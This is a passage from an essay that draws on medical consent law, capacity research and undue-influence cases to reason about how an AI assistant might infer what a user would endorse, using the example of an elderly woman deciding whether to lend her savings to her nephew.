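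Later courts have sometimes interpreted "reasonable" generously. McGivern and Ivolgina describe a gynaecologist who removed a woman's womb without her consent to treat pain and bleeding, although she was hoping to have a baby. Her chances were small at 46, but the judge found her hope reasonable and concluded that a reasonable person in her position would have put up with the pain.

Canadian courts use a fully subjective test when a patient sues the manufacturer of a medical product. In a case about breast implants, the Supreme Court reasoned that manufacturers are more likely than doctors to exaggerate a product's value and play down its risks out of self-interest. Nelson and Caulfield doubt that this distinction is sound, because doctors can be self-interested too. If the distinction does hold, companies that sell AI assistants look more like manufacturers than doctors. A developer that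 earns more when people take its assistant's advice shouldn't get to decide which of those people's worries are reasonable.

### When the answer is "not yet"

A warning may also lead someone to wait. In *Chester v. Afshar* (House of Lords, 2004), a surgeon had not warned a patient that a back operation carried a 1–2% risk of serious harm. The operation went wrong, although the surgeon hadn't performed it carelessly. The trial judge found that, if warned, the patient would not have had the operation when she did, but didn't find that she would never have had it. The risk would have been the same on another day and with another surgeon.

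It is hard to say whether the missing warning caused her injury. If she had waited a month, she would have had a 98–99% chance of avoiding it, so in one sense the missing warning did cause it. But a warning wouldn't have made the operation safer, because she would have faced the same 1–2% risk later. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, nevertheless decided in her favour.

The High Court of Australia had reached a similar result in *Chappel v Hart* (1998). The patient would eventually have needed the operation anyway, but if warned, she would have postponed it and looked for the most experienced surgeon. Two majority judges thought a more experienced surgeon would have reduced the risk, while the minority thought the risk would have been the same.

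Ana might also want to wait, perhaps until she has seen the next set of accounts. A learner that only predicts whether she would lend or refuse will miss this option. Waiting a week may do little harm, and the assistant could use that time to show her the debts. But if the nephew's creditors will close the business on Friday, waiting would have the same effect as refusing, and the assistant should tell her so.

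### The three tests applied to Ana

Suppose the assistant sends the money without mentioning the debts, the business fails, and Ana says she would never have lent the money if she had known.

Under the objective test, we would ask whether a prudent 68-year-old would have lent most of her savings to a business with those debts, and she probably would not have. Under the subjective test, we would ask whether Ana herself would have made the loan. If she had written to her sister a year earlier that she would rather move into one room than see her nephew go bankrupt, that message would be better evidence than what she says now, and it would suggest that she would have made it.

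The modified objective test gives a less definite answer, because a reasonable person who loved her nephew that much might or might not lend the money. We would also have to leave out unreasonable fears, such as a groundless fear that her family will disown her, even if that fear would have determined the real Ana's choice.

The modified test therefore gives Ana information and also requires her concerns to be reasonable. This requirement is easy to defend when it corrects a false belief, such as her belief about what the family would do, but much harder when the judge simply has different priorities. Nelson and Caulfield cite a suggestion that would help, which is to call a concern unreasonable only if it doesn't fit the person's own ranking of their basic values. By that standard, Ana's willingness to live in one room for her nephew's sake could be reasonable.

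The subjective test is the right one for learning what Ana would endorse. What a prudent person would do is still useful evidence when the learner has little data about her, but it should count for less as the data grows.

### What carries over to a learner

Developers could borrow the courts' caution about statements people make once they know how things turned out. Suppose an assistant gives ten people the same good investment advice and explains the risks. Seven make money and three lose it. If those three then rate the advice badly, a system trained on the ratings may learn to avoid risks that all ten knowingly accepted. Asking people for their approval before they know the result would avoid this.

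But a learner should still consider some later judgments, even though New South Wales ignores most of them. The Claude users who regretted sending AI-drafted messages may have learned something about themselves as well as how things turned out. A learner should try to distinguish someone who now understands the choice better from someone who only knows the outcome. Courts can rarely do this, because the patient usually has a claim for damages that depends on the answer.

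Other parts of the law carry over less well. A court considers what a patient would have chosen only after something has gone wrong, and the D.C. Circuit noted that an undisclosed risk has no legal consequence if it never occurs. A preference learner has to make that judgment before any harm occurs. It also has to account for the harm of not acting, for instance if the business would have survived with Ana's money.

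A learner also should not copy the law's standard of proof. A civil court generally accepts whatever is more likely than not, so a 51% chance that the patient would have refused is enough. This makes sense when a judge decides which side bears a loss that has already happened, but an assistant choosing whether to act should also consider how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly sending Ana's money would be four times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the assistant should be more than 80% sure of her approval before sending it. At 80%, the expected losses are equal, because a 20% chance of the worse mistake balances an 80% chance of the lesser one.

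Judges estimate what a patient would have said because nobody can go back and have the conversation. Ana's assistant can still tell her about the debts and ask, so in most cases it shouldn't have to rely on such an estimate.

The law also distinguishes failing to inform a patient of a risk from acting without the patient's consent. In the first case, it is a defence to a claim for damages that the patient would have agreed anyway. McGivern and Ivolgina describe a woman who had agreed only to the removal of an ovary. She bled during the operation, and her doctor worried that the stitches could lead to a dangerous pregnancy later, so the doctor put clips on her fallopian tubes, which left her infertile. The doctor argued that the consent form covered this because it allowed "immediately necessary" measures, but the court found for the patient. Likewise, if Ana has only asked her assistant to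 look into the loan, it should not send the money just because it predicts that she would agree.

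## Capacity to decide, and how far it may be enhanced

In consent law, the hypothetical patient has better information than the real one but the same mental abilities. Better information only helps someone who can use it. Late in the evening, Ana may read the list of debts twice without taking it in, so the hypothetical Ana should probably be rested as well as informed. But if extra ability makes her verdict a better guide, it isn't obvious where to stop adding it. We need to know the minimum ability a hypothetical person must have, and whether they can also have too much.

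### Four abilities

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (1995), the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum measured four abilities that correspond to the standards American courts use to judge decision-making capacity.

*Understanding* means grasping the relevant facts, so Ana should be able to explain in her own words what the business owes. *Appreciation* means recognizing that the facts apply to her. She might understand that most people who lend to failing businesses lose their money, and still not believe that she could lose hers. *Reasoning* means using the facts to reach a decision by comparing the options and working out how each would affect her daily life. *Expressing a choice* means settling on an option and communicating it.

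Grisso and Appelbaum tested hospital patients in three American cities: 75 with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race, from the same area, and of similar age and education. They tested understanding by asking people to paraphrase five paragraphs about an illness and its treatments. They tested reasoning by asking people to recommend a treatment for an imaginary patient, explain the choice, and solve small problems involving probabilities.

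Only the patients took the appreciation test. If a patient thought that treatment couldn't help, the researchers asked them to imagine that their reason was false, and gave them a low score only if they still saw no possible benefit. Among the patients who dismissed treatment, those with schizophrenia most often believed that someone meant it to harm them, while those with depression most often believed they were too sick for anything to work.

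The researchers set the "impaired" range for understanding and reasoning so low that fewer than 5% of any healthy group fell into it. They also used a very strict cut-off for appreciation.

| Result | Schizophrenia | Depression | Heart disease | Healthy comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired understanding | 28.0% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Impaired reasoning | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Impaired appreciation | 22.6% | 11.9% | 2.4% | Not tested |
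| Adequate on every test taken | 48.1% | 76.1% | 87.8% | 96.0% |

A diagnosis is therefore a poor substitute for testing the person. About three-quarters of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on any single test, but only about half did so on all three, because different patients failed different tests. A court that requires only understanding will find many more people capable than one that requires all the abilities.

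These figures probably underestimate how common impairment is, because doctors asked the researchers not to approach some of the most disturbed patients. Grisso and Appelbaum also warn that an "impaired" score doesn't mean someone is legally incapable. The cut-offs show which scores are rare, and the ability a person needs depends on the decision.

Understanding improved when the researchers went through the material again, one paragraph at a time. The average score of the patients with schizophrenia rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10, slightly above the healthy group's first average. The healthy group improved too, and everyone was hearing the information for a second time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from repetition. Some severely disturbed patients still understood little. But if Ana doesn't follow the accounts at first, her assistant should explain them again in smaller pieces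 before concluding that she can't understand them.

Grisso and Appelbaum also noticed that doctors tend to question a patient's capacity only when the patient refuses treatment. Only about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse, far fewer than the share with impaired abilities, so most impaired patients agree and their capacity goes unchecked. An assistant that questioned Ana's capacity only when she rejected its advice would repeat this mistake.

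### Scoring an actual decision

The research tests were too long for everyday use and asked everyone the same questions. Grisso and Appelbaum therefore developed the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a shorter interview about the patient's own illness and treatment. The interviewer scores each answer 2, 1 or 0. Understanding is worth up to 6 points, appreciation 4, reasoning 8 and expressing a choice 2. *The MacCAT-T* (1997) reported that different raters agreed closely in a trial with 40 patients and 40 healthy people.

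The interviewer doesn't add the four scores together, since a high score for reasoning could then hide a complete failure to understand. There is also no validated pass mark, so someone still has to judge whether the person has capacity, using the scores as evidence.

Stating a choice can be much easier than the other parts of making a decision. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with the disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice but only 0.7 out of 2 for understanding the treatment's benefits and risks. If a preference learner's only data is Ana's clear instruction to send the money, that is mainly evidence that she can state a choice, the ability these patients found easiest.

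Low scores can also reflect missing information. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* (Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 56 German patients who had just consented to treatment. The patients averaged 3.3 out of 6 for understanding and 4.8 out of 8 for reasoning. Many didn't know whether their cancer was curable, and hardly any mentioned the option of treating only the symptoms. Perhaps they couldn't take this in, or nobody had explained it well.

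About half of the patients who filled in an anxiety questionnaire had clinically relevant symptoms. More anxious patients felt more torn about their decision, but Sommerlatte and colleagues found no significant link between anxiety and MacCAT-T scores. The sample was small, and the Alzheimer's study found that anxiety affected capacity. Still, an assistant shouldn't infer from a distressed message that Ana lacks the capacity to decide.

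Even experts' general impressions of a person are unreliable. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five doctors from different specialties interviewed 34 people with schizophrenia and rated their abilities. The ratings varied greatly between doctors and had little relation to the results of a structured interview. Each doctor discussed situations from their own field, which may explain part of the disagreement. A language model that guessed at someone's capacity from their writing style would probably have less evidence than these doctors had.

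### The Mental Capacity Act

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, begins with a presumption that people can decide for themselves. Anyone who disputes this must show that incapacity is more likely than not. They must also have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they can't rely merely on the person's choice being unwise.

People lack capacity under the Act if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the decision. They are unable to make it if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not deciding. Retaining it for a short time can be enough, and people count as understanding it if they can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures.

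A person has or lacks capacity for a particular matter at a particular time. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* state that people can lose it temporarily, or lack it for one matter and have it for another. So even if Ana couldn't understand the loan tonight, her assistant would have no reason to doubt what she wants for dinner, or what she decides about the loan next week.

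Neither Ana's age nor the riskiness of the loan can establish that she lacks capacity. Ordinary tiredness probably wouldn't either, unless she were too exhausted to follow even a simple explanation. The threshold is deliberately low because someone else may get to decide for people who fall below it. A person can be well above it and still judge badly, so Ana's judgment after a night's sleep may be better evidence of what is good for her than her judgment the evening before, even though she was legally capable then.

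If someone lacks capacity, others must act in their best interests. They must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, and involve the person as far as possible. Under section 4(6), they must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if they had capacity, and anything else the person would be likely to take into account. Parliament had not amended the wording of the Act's first four sections by April 2026.

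The modest hypothetical in section 4(6) supplies the missing ability to decide without making the person wiser, kinder or better informed than other people. It also concerns what would *influence* their decision, which is easier to determine than what they would decide.

The leading case on best interests is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). James, who was 68, went into hospital in May 2012 and needed a ventilator after an infection. Within months he could no longer decide about his treatment, though he seemed to recognize his family and enjoy their visits. The hospital asked the court to declare that it would be in his best interests to withhold painful treatments, such as resuscitation, if he got worse, but his family disagreed. The trial judge refused the hospital's request. The Court of Appeal granted it in December, and James died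 ten days later.

The Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal should have considered James's own point of view, not that of a reasonable patient. This included whether treatment could restore a quality of life that he would find worthwhile. But the Court of Appeal had still reached the right result, because James's condition was so much worse by December.

Taking James's point of view didn't mean doing whatever he would have chosen. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers (2013) emphasize in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust (Respondent) v James (Appellant)* that the Act has no such rule. Lady Hale wrote that "We cannot always have what we want", and even a fully capable patient can't order a doctor to provide a treatment. The evidence of what James would have chosen was also thin, and the lawyers agreed only that he would probably have wanted treatment until it became hopeless.

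Lady Hale added that a patient's views may change under the strain of illness. This makes it harder to say what "if he had capacity" should mean. Before his illness, James might have dreaded life on a ventilator without knowing how much he would still enjoy his family's visits. If we imagine him with his abilities restored, we shouldn't also restore the expectations he had when healthy.

### The best interpretation of will and preferences

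*General comment No. 1* (UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, 2014) rejects this whole approach. It objects to taking away people's right to decide because of a diagnosis, the bad consequences of their choice, or a poor result on a test of decision-making ability. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a diagnosis or a bad choice isn't enough by itself to remove that right, but the test of ability is central. The committee thinks that people apply such tests in a discriminatory way, and that nobody can assess how another person's mind works as accurately as the tests require.

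The committee wants states to help people make their own decisions and to stop appointing others to decide for them. If nobody can establish what an adult wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

People who have had a severe intellectual disability since birth have no earlier capacity to decide for us to restore. If we imagined them with that capacity, we would have to invent much of what they would believe and value. It seems better to interpret what they actually enjoy, seek out and avoid.

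The standard is less helpful when a person's wishes are clear but seem to come from an illness. A delirious patient may plainly demand that a nurse remove a breathing tube, and the nurse has to decide whether to do it. The committee's partial answer is that people can plan in advance and choose when the plan takes effect. For example, Ana could tell her assistant never to send large sums after ten at night, which would be a form of ratification.

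*Best interests, benefit, will and preference* (2022) surveys criticism of the committee's position. George Szmukler, a psychiatrist, calls it absolutist and notes how far it departs from centuries of law on involuntary treatment. Others find it inconsistent with the rest of the convention. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* (2016) adds that the committee never precisely defines what "best interests" or "will and preferences" requires.

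*Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* (Skowron, 2019) raises the most useful objection for preference learning, which is that the best interpretation is not simply the most accurate one, because interpreting people can change what they want. Offering someone a new option may give them a new preference, and so may undermining their confidence. In either case, the interpreter could describe the resulting preference accurately, but only the one who offered the option treated the person well. Skowron therefore thinks that "best" should describe how the interpreter acts, including whether they respect the person's rights. On this view, an assistant would fail if it wore Ana down with questions and then correctly reported that she no longer wanted to lend.

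The committee has not softened its position. In findings compiled by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it criticizes Finland for keeping many people under guardianship and doing too little to replace guardianship with support.

Both approaches lead to much the same treatment of a tired Ana, because both require helping her decide before anyone decides for her. The committee's doubts about testing matter more when an AI system does the assessing. Even trained doctors disagree about capacity, and the best-known interview has no pass mark, so signs that someone may lack capacity are a good reason for a learner to explain again or wait, but a poor reason to replace the person's decision with a prediction.

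### When a judge has too much ability

The hypothetical person could be improved long after they had become fully capable. Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". The size matters because Carlsmith suspects that anyone with full information would need memory and concepts far beyond a human's.

Galaxy Joe shows ordinary Joe his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why it is good, beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness and mentioning abstract jazz. It probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

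Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or the process that made him may have replaced Joe's values with alien ones. Joe knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process, but brainwashing would also produce agreement. We might share Rosati's worry that galaxy Joe is no longer the same person. Carlsmith thinks some psychological continuity between them might be enough, but even then Joe has to decide whether to trust the process.

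The exercise looks even stranger when Carlsmith goes beyond the dog with a god's intellect and asks what an ant, or even a rock, would value if it knew everything. We could build a brilliant mind starting from an ant, but nearly everything in it would come from our choices about how to build it, because an ant has no views about art or justice to develop. Humans start with much more, including opinions about how they would like to change, but perhaps not enough to determine what a galaxy-sized mind would care about.

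We can't disqualify someone's verdict just because we can't follow their reasons. A seven-year-old may not understand why an adult wants them to learn to read, and the adult is still right. But adults share many of a child's needs, and countless people have grown up and can describe both childhood and adulthood, while nobody has experienced being galaxy Joe and can tell us about it.

We also trust experts whose calculations we can't follow, because we can check their results. Joe could test galaxy Joe's forecasts about which companies will fail and reasonably come to rely on them, but he couldn't run a similar test of whether the patterns of light matter more than the puppies.

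Carlsmith is more comfortable with another imaginary adviser, a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere, watch other people's lives and see how different choices would turn out. The ghost has unlimited time and patience, but it isn't much cleverer than he is and can't understand anything he couldn't, which is why he trusts it more. His trust gradually weakens when he imagines the ghost copying itself, modifying its mind and founding a civilization. The example shows that we can give someone far more experience without giving them a different kind of mind, although Sobel's doubts about combining many lives would still apply.

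### Restoring, supporting and exceeding

Restoring an ability returns someone to a condition they have been in before. We know roughly what Ana is like when rested because she has slept well in the past, and her assistant can often check its prediction by waiting until morning.

Supporting an ability makes the task easier without changing the person. The assistant might explain the accounts in smaller pieces, draw a chart of Ana's monthly budget, or keep a list of the points she has already considered. It can use abilities far beyond hers to help. If it could forecast the business's chances better than any accountant, it should tell Ana the forecast and how reliable its earlier forecasts have been. She can use the forecast without being able to make it herself.

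Giving the hypothetical Ana abilities beyond the human range means deferring to the priorities of someone nobody has ever met. There may be many ways to construct her that lead to different priorities. It is safer to use the extra ability to improve the assistant's account of the facts and leave the judgment to an Ana with abilities within the human range.

The MacArthur researchers' paraphrasing task suggests a rough upper limit on enhancement. If the enhanced Ana could explain her verdict well enough for the actual Ana, rested and with help, to restate the main reasons in her own words, we would have some evidence that the enhancement developed Ana's own thinking. This limit would exclude some verdicts that are correct but too hard to explain. An assistant could still treat those verdicts as reasons for caution, much as Yudkowsky suggests using distant extrapolations to rule actions out.

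For tonight's loan decision, the assistant should imagine Ana as alert as she is on an ordinary good morning, though not necessarily perfectly calm. Even if she is tired every evening, it should use her better hours as the baseline, as long as she really has them. If she has slept badly for years, those hours may be rare, and support will help her more than imagining a rested Ana she hardly remembers being.

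We also need to know why tired Ana and rested Ana disagree. Perhaps tired Ana wants to lend because she has lost track of the debts, a mistake that sleep would correct. Or perhaps she remembers every figure and feels more generous at night. In that case her priorities change between night and morning, and being more alert in the morning doesn't by itself make those priorities more truly hers.

If the decision can wait until tomorrow, the assistant can tell her so and go through the debts with her again after breakfast. It could ask her to describe in her own words how she would live if the money never came back. If she can do that and still wants to lend, her choice may be unwise, but her tiredness no longer gives the assistant a reason to doubt it.

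## Undue influence and legitimate persuasion

Even if Ana agreed to the loan after sleeping well and checking the accounts carefully, her assistant still wouldn't know whether her nephew had persuaded her or worn her down. Judges have to make this distinction when someone wants to undo a gift or guarantee made for a person close to them. Because people influence each other all the time, judges object only to *undue influence*, which leaves a person's consent too little their own for the gift or guarantee to stand.

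### From trust to a presumption

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said he had unduly influenced her. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, thought influence was undue when we can't fairly treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will. He didn't think a more precise definition was possible, because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

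Lawyers call it *actual* undue influence when a wife in this position proves what her husband did, for instance that he threatened her. They call it *presumed* undue influence when she proves facts from which a judge may infer that he misused his influence. Lord Clyde, another of the judges, disliked these labels because they confuse what undue influence is with how someone proves it, when by the end of a trial the court will have found either that it happened or that it didn't.

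The presumption is useful because influence often leaves no evidence. People who trust someone to look after their affairs may go along with whatever that person proposes, without any threats or even arguments. So a judge first looks for a relationship of trust, or one that gives one person some other hold over the other. Judges must assume influence between parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient. A wife has to prove that she relied on her husband, because it is not strange for her to give him large sums out of affection.

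A transaction between people in a relationship of trust is suspect only if it also *calls for an explanation*. Otherwise every birthday present from a child to a parent would be suspect. The rule comes from *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887). In 1871 a wealthy merchant's daughter joined an Anglican sisterhood, where she took vows of poverty and obedience and gave away everything she had. The Spectator put the sum at £8,000 and reported that the trial evidence showed she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer. The Court of Appeal still found undue influence. The sisterhood's rules barred her from consulting outsiders without the superior's permission.

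Lord Justice Lindley held that someone who makes a small gift must prove that the recipient actually used influence to get it. But if the gift is too large to be reasonably explained by friendship, family feeling, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient has to justify it. Miss Allcard still lost, because she left the sisterhood in 1879 and didn't sue until 1885. The court's reliance on her long silence is easier to defend than reliance on her original consent would be, because the superior no longer had any hold over her after she left.

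Once someone has proved both the trust and the need for an explanation, the burden of producing evidence shifts to the other side. In an 1881 case, a father short of money persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressured them, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won. Lord Nicholls added that the worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation must be.

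The usual way to *rebut the presumption* is to show that the person had independent advice. Such advice is only evidence, because people can understand exactly what they are giving away and still be acting under someone's influence, so the judge has to decide whether the advice freed them from it. In *Inche Noriah v. Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), an elderly woman gave property to the nephew who managed her affairs. An independent lawyer advised her in good faith, but he didn't know that the gift was nearly everything she owned, and he didn't explain that she could leave the property to her nephew in her will instead. The judges set the gift aside.

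### What a bank has to do

The bank in these cases wants to rely on the wife's signature but doesn't know what her husband said to her at home. Ana's assistant is in a similar position when it receives her instruction, although it may have more information about her than a bank would.

The House of Lords held that a bank must take a fixed set of precautions whenever the relationship between the guarantor and the borrower isn't commercial. The bank doesn't have to find out whether a husband has misused his influence, because questioning every wife closely enough would be intrusive, expensive and often inconclusive. It must contact the wife directly, explain why it wants her to see a solicitor, and ask her to choose one. It must send the solicitor details of the husband's debts and the new loan, and explain any suspicion that he has misled or pressured her. It should then wait for the solicitor's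 written confirmation.

The solicitor should meet the wife without her husband and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. The solicitor should also discuss with her what the couple own and how else they could repay the debt. The solicitor must make clear that the decision is hers and ask whether she wants to proceed or negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on what she could owe.

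The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to do much more, including satisfying themselves that the client was free from improper influence and ceasing to act for her if she insisted on a transaction they couldn't sensibly have advised her to enter. Lord Nicholls rejected this, agreeing with a judge who had said in 1911 that independent advice doesn't mean independent approval. A solicitor who thinks the guarantee unwise should say so, but the wife may still sign it for her own reasons. The solicitor should refuse to continue only if someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

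These precautions protect people better against ignorance than against pressure. Lord Bingham expected them to remove nearly all the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her. The wives' lawyers said the advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. Even a careful solicitor may not be able to undo the effects of a wife's years of giving in to her husband. But the solicitor does meet her without her husband, which may help her more than the explanation does.

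### Why the Supreme Court preferred a bright line

The UK Supreme Court considered when a bank must take these precautions in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025). In 2011 Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable but financially secure. According to Lloyd's Law Reporter (2025), she had a mortgage-free home worth £600,000 and around £150,000 in savings. She began a relationship with a builder, Mr Bishop, who persuaded her to exchange her home and savings for an already mortgaged property he was building.

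In 2013 the couple remortgaged that property for £384,000. Bishop had told the bank that the money would pay off the existing mortgage and buy another property for the couple to let. The bank also required him to pay off a £25,000 car loan and £14,500 on his credit card. In fact he used the money to pay his former wife and clear the existing mortgage. The relationship ended, the couple fell behind on the payments, and in 2021 the bank went to court for possession of the property, where Waller-Edwards was still living.

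The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, but this didn't settle whether she could escape the mortgage. Banks have to take precautions when one partner guarantees the other's debts, but not usually when a couple borrow together for joint purposes. This loan appeared to combine the two. Bishop's own debts made up £39,500 of it, just over 10%. As the barrister Rebekah Batt explains in *Undue Influence and Property Charges*, the trial judge treated whether the loan resembled a guarantee as a question of fact and degree, and thought a tenth was too little. Two higher courts also ruled for the bank.

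In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts' decisions. It held that a bank must take the precautions whenever more than a trivial part of a non-commercial loan will, on the face of it, pay off one borrower's debts. The judges reasoned that adding joint borrowing doesn't make it less likely that someone has pressured a partner into taking on the rest. Lenders can't assess that risk, which varies greatly between couples, but they can see from the application whether one person is taking on another's debt for nothing in return. Because the precautions are simple and cheap, it is reasonable to take them even when most couples turn out not to need them.

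Batt reports that the Court of Appeal had thought such a rule too onerous and likely to cause disputes about what counts as trivial. She expects lenders' costs to rise and borrowers to challenge old loans. These are real drawbacks, but judging the whole transaction has a further disadvantage for an AI system, because people can hide a suspicious part inside a more attractive whole. If Ana's assistant used that approach, her nephew could ask her to borrow for a holiday flat they would share and add his business debts to the loan. With a bright line, the assistant would check those debts separately. It also wouldn't have to accuse him of manipulating her, because the rule only determines when to take precautions.

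### Pressure without trust

People can also exert undue influence over someone who doesn't particularly trust them. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal court considered the claim of Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher whom police had arrested on charges of homosexual activity. He said that he had gone forty hours without sleep when his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. They told him that he should resign immediately, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that if he refused, they would dismiss him and publicize the proceedings. He signed a resignation, but tried to get his job back after the criminal charges were dismissed a month later.

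The court found no unlawful threat, because the officials were entitled, and even obliged, to begin dismissal proceedings. Odorizzi hadn't properly alleged fraud, and he had known the important facts. But the court held that his account, if true, could amount to undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence required a mismatch between the two sides, which could come from one person's weakness, the other's excessive pressure, or both. The court left it to a trial to decide whether this had happened.

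The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

1. The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. The parties complete the transaction in an unusual place.
3. One side insists on finishing at once.
4. That side puts extreme emphasis on the harm that delay would cause.
5. Several people try to persuade one person.
6. That person has no outside adviser.
7. The persuaders say that there is no time to consult one.

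No single sign is conclusive, but several together may show that the pressure was excessive. The court contrasted such cases with ordinary regrets, such as that of a woman who buys a dress on impulse. She can't return it just because the saleswoman was persuasive and a friend later finds it unfashionable.

The court also said the officials could have behaved properly by waiting a day or two, calling Odorizzi to the office during business hours, explaining his options, and letting him consult a lawyer and decide overnight. This well-specified hypothetical changes the time, the place and the pressure, but leaves Odorizzi's values, his legal position and nearly all his information the same. The court thought that, on his version of events, he would never have resigned under those conditions.

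English judges currently apply a stricter rule to wills. The law firm Blake Morgan explains in *Modernising wills law* that courts do not presume undue influence, so a challenger must prove that coercion overpowered the person's wishes and changed what they left to whom. The Law Commission, the law reform adviser for England and Wales, argues in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that this is too hard to prove. The pressure often happens in private, and the person who made the will is dead by the time anyone challenges it.

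The commission therefore recommends allowing judges to infer undue influence when the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. They would consider the suspected person's relationship with the testator, that person's conduct in connection with the will, and the circumstances in which the testator made it. Whoever relied on the will would then have to show that it reflected the testator's freely formed intentions. The commission left the government to decide whether to change the law. Its proposal would place the burden of proof on the side most likely to know what happened, though an honest carer might lose a genuine gift because nobody else heard the conversation that led to it.

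### The novel and the bliss machine

An influence that changes someone's values without threatening or rushing them is harder to judge. Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists, and a machine that produces blissful experiences. People who use the machine regularly come to regard time in it as the highest good, because their brains receive reward signals like those from travel, good food or love, only stronger. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change their mind too. It might show them how good these experiences really are, or give them an addiction they would be glad to have.

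The California court's description of undue influence doesn't help with the novel, because the novel changes readers by convincing their judgment. An altruist could read it at leisure, discuss it with friends and still end up an egoist. Someone could also enter the bliss machine freely, after taking all the advice they wanted. If its operator then persuaded them to sign over their house in return for more time inside, a judge could examine the relationship and the transaction. But if they only came to prefer the machine to their friends, there would be no transaction for the judge to set aside.

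The content test might cover these cases, since it treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked no matter what it promoted. A fiery speaker who could convince us of anything would fail the test, and so would a pattern of pixels that could make us want anything its designer chose.

However, this test excludes too much, including ordinary trust and love of one's home town. A patient who takes whatever tablets her doctor prescribes may be making sensible use of his knowledge.

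The test also allows too much. The novel may work only because of its particular story and arguments, so the same author couldn't have made readers care most about collecting stamps. The novel would then pass, but the altruist's worry would remain. Ana's nephew might pass too. Suppose she would refuse him money for a sports car but can't refuse when he says the family will fall apart if the business closes. Her response depends on what he says, but he may still be overpowering her.

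The obvious reason for using the test is that a process that ignores content is unlikely to lead people to the truth about their good. This reason also applies only on the evidential view, so defenders of the constitutive view need another reason to object to such processes.

The test is more useful if we change only the facts that ought to matter to the decision. Ana's assistant could ask whether she would still have agreed if the debts had been ten times as large, or if the business had already closed. If her nephew's tears would have led her to agree each time, her agreement doesn't depend on the facts about this loan. He might have overwhelmed her, or she might be willing to do anything for him and know it, so the assistant still has to find out which.

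English judges treat trust in much the same way. A person who would agree to anything a trusted relative proposed fails the content test. That gives the judge a reason to look at what the relative proposed and who gained from it, but it doesn't by itself invalidate what the person agreed to.

### Judging influence without a theory of true values

Judges in these cases mostly examine how one person obtained another's agreement, what their relationship was, and whether someone independent advised the person who agreed. They don't need to know what that person truly valued. In *Allcard*, Lindley explained that the doctrine aims to protect people from being victimized by others, not from their own folly.

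This helps anyone specifying hypothetical conditions. Ana's friends may never agree on whether she should care more about security or about her nephew, but they could agree on whether he was in the room, whether he hid the debts and whether he gave her time to think. Conditions about these matters can also pass the blindness test, and they don't require developers to decide which of her values an ideal Ana would have.

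The approach isn't completely neutral about values, because judges need some idea of ordinary motives to decide which transactions call for an explanation. The House of Lords thought a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts usually didn't call for one, since their fortunes are normally tied together, whereas a gift of everything one owns to a convent did. People with unusual commitments will therefore attract more suspicion. This is tolerable if suspicion leads only to questions and independent advice, but much less tolerable if an AI system treats an unusual motive as proof that someone has manipulated the user.

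A more serious limitation is that judges can set a gift aside and return the property without deciding what the giver would otherwise have done. A learner that disregards Ana's consent still has to estimate what she would endorse without the undue influence, and it could easily remove too much from its model of her. If it removed her nephew from her life altogether, the modeled Ana would have no reason to lend him anything.

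The doctrine also covers only influence that one person misuses over another, so it doesn't address the influence of a book, a machine, or an upbringing that taught Ana never to refuse family. Conditions based on it can exclude some verdicts that clearly shouldn't count, but they can't guarantee that the rest come from values a person ought to keep.

### Ana and her nephew

English judges automatically assume influence in some relationships, but not between an aunt and nephew. If Ana's nephew does her banking and she signs whatever he puts in front of her, she could easily prove that she relies on him. If she has always managed her own money and thinks he is hopeless with it, she would probably have to show that he actually pressured her.

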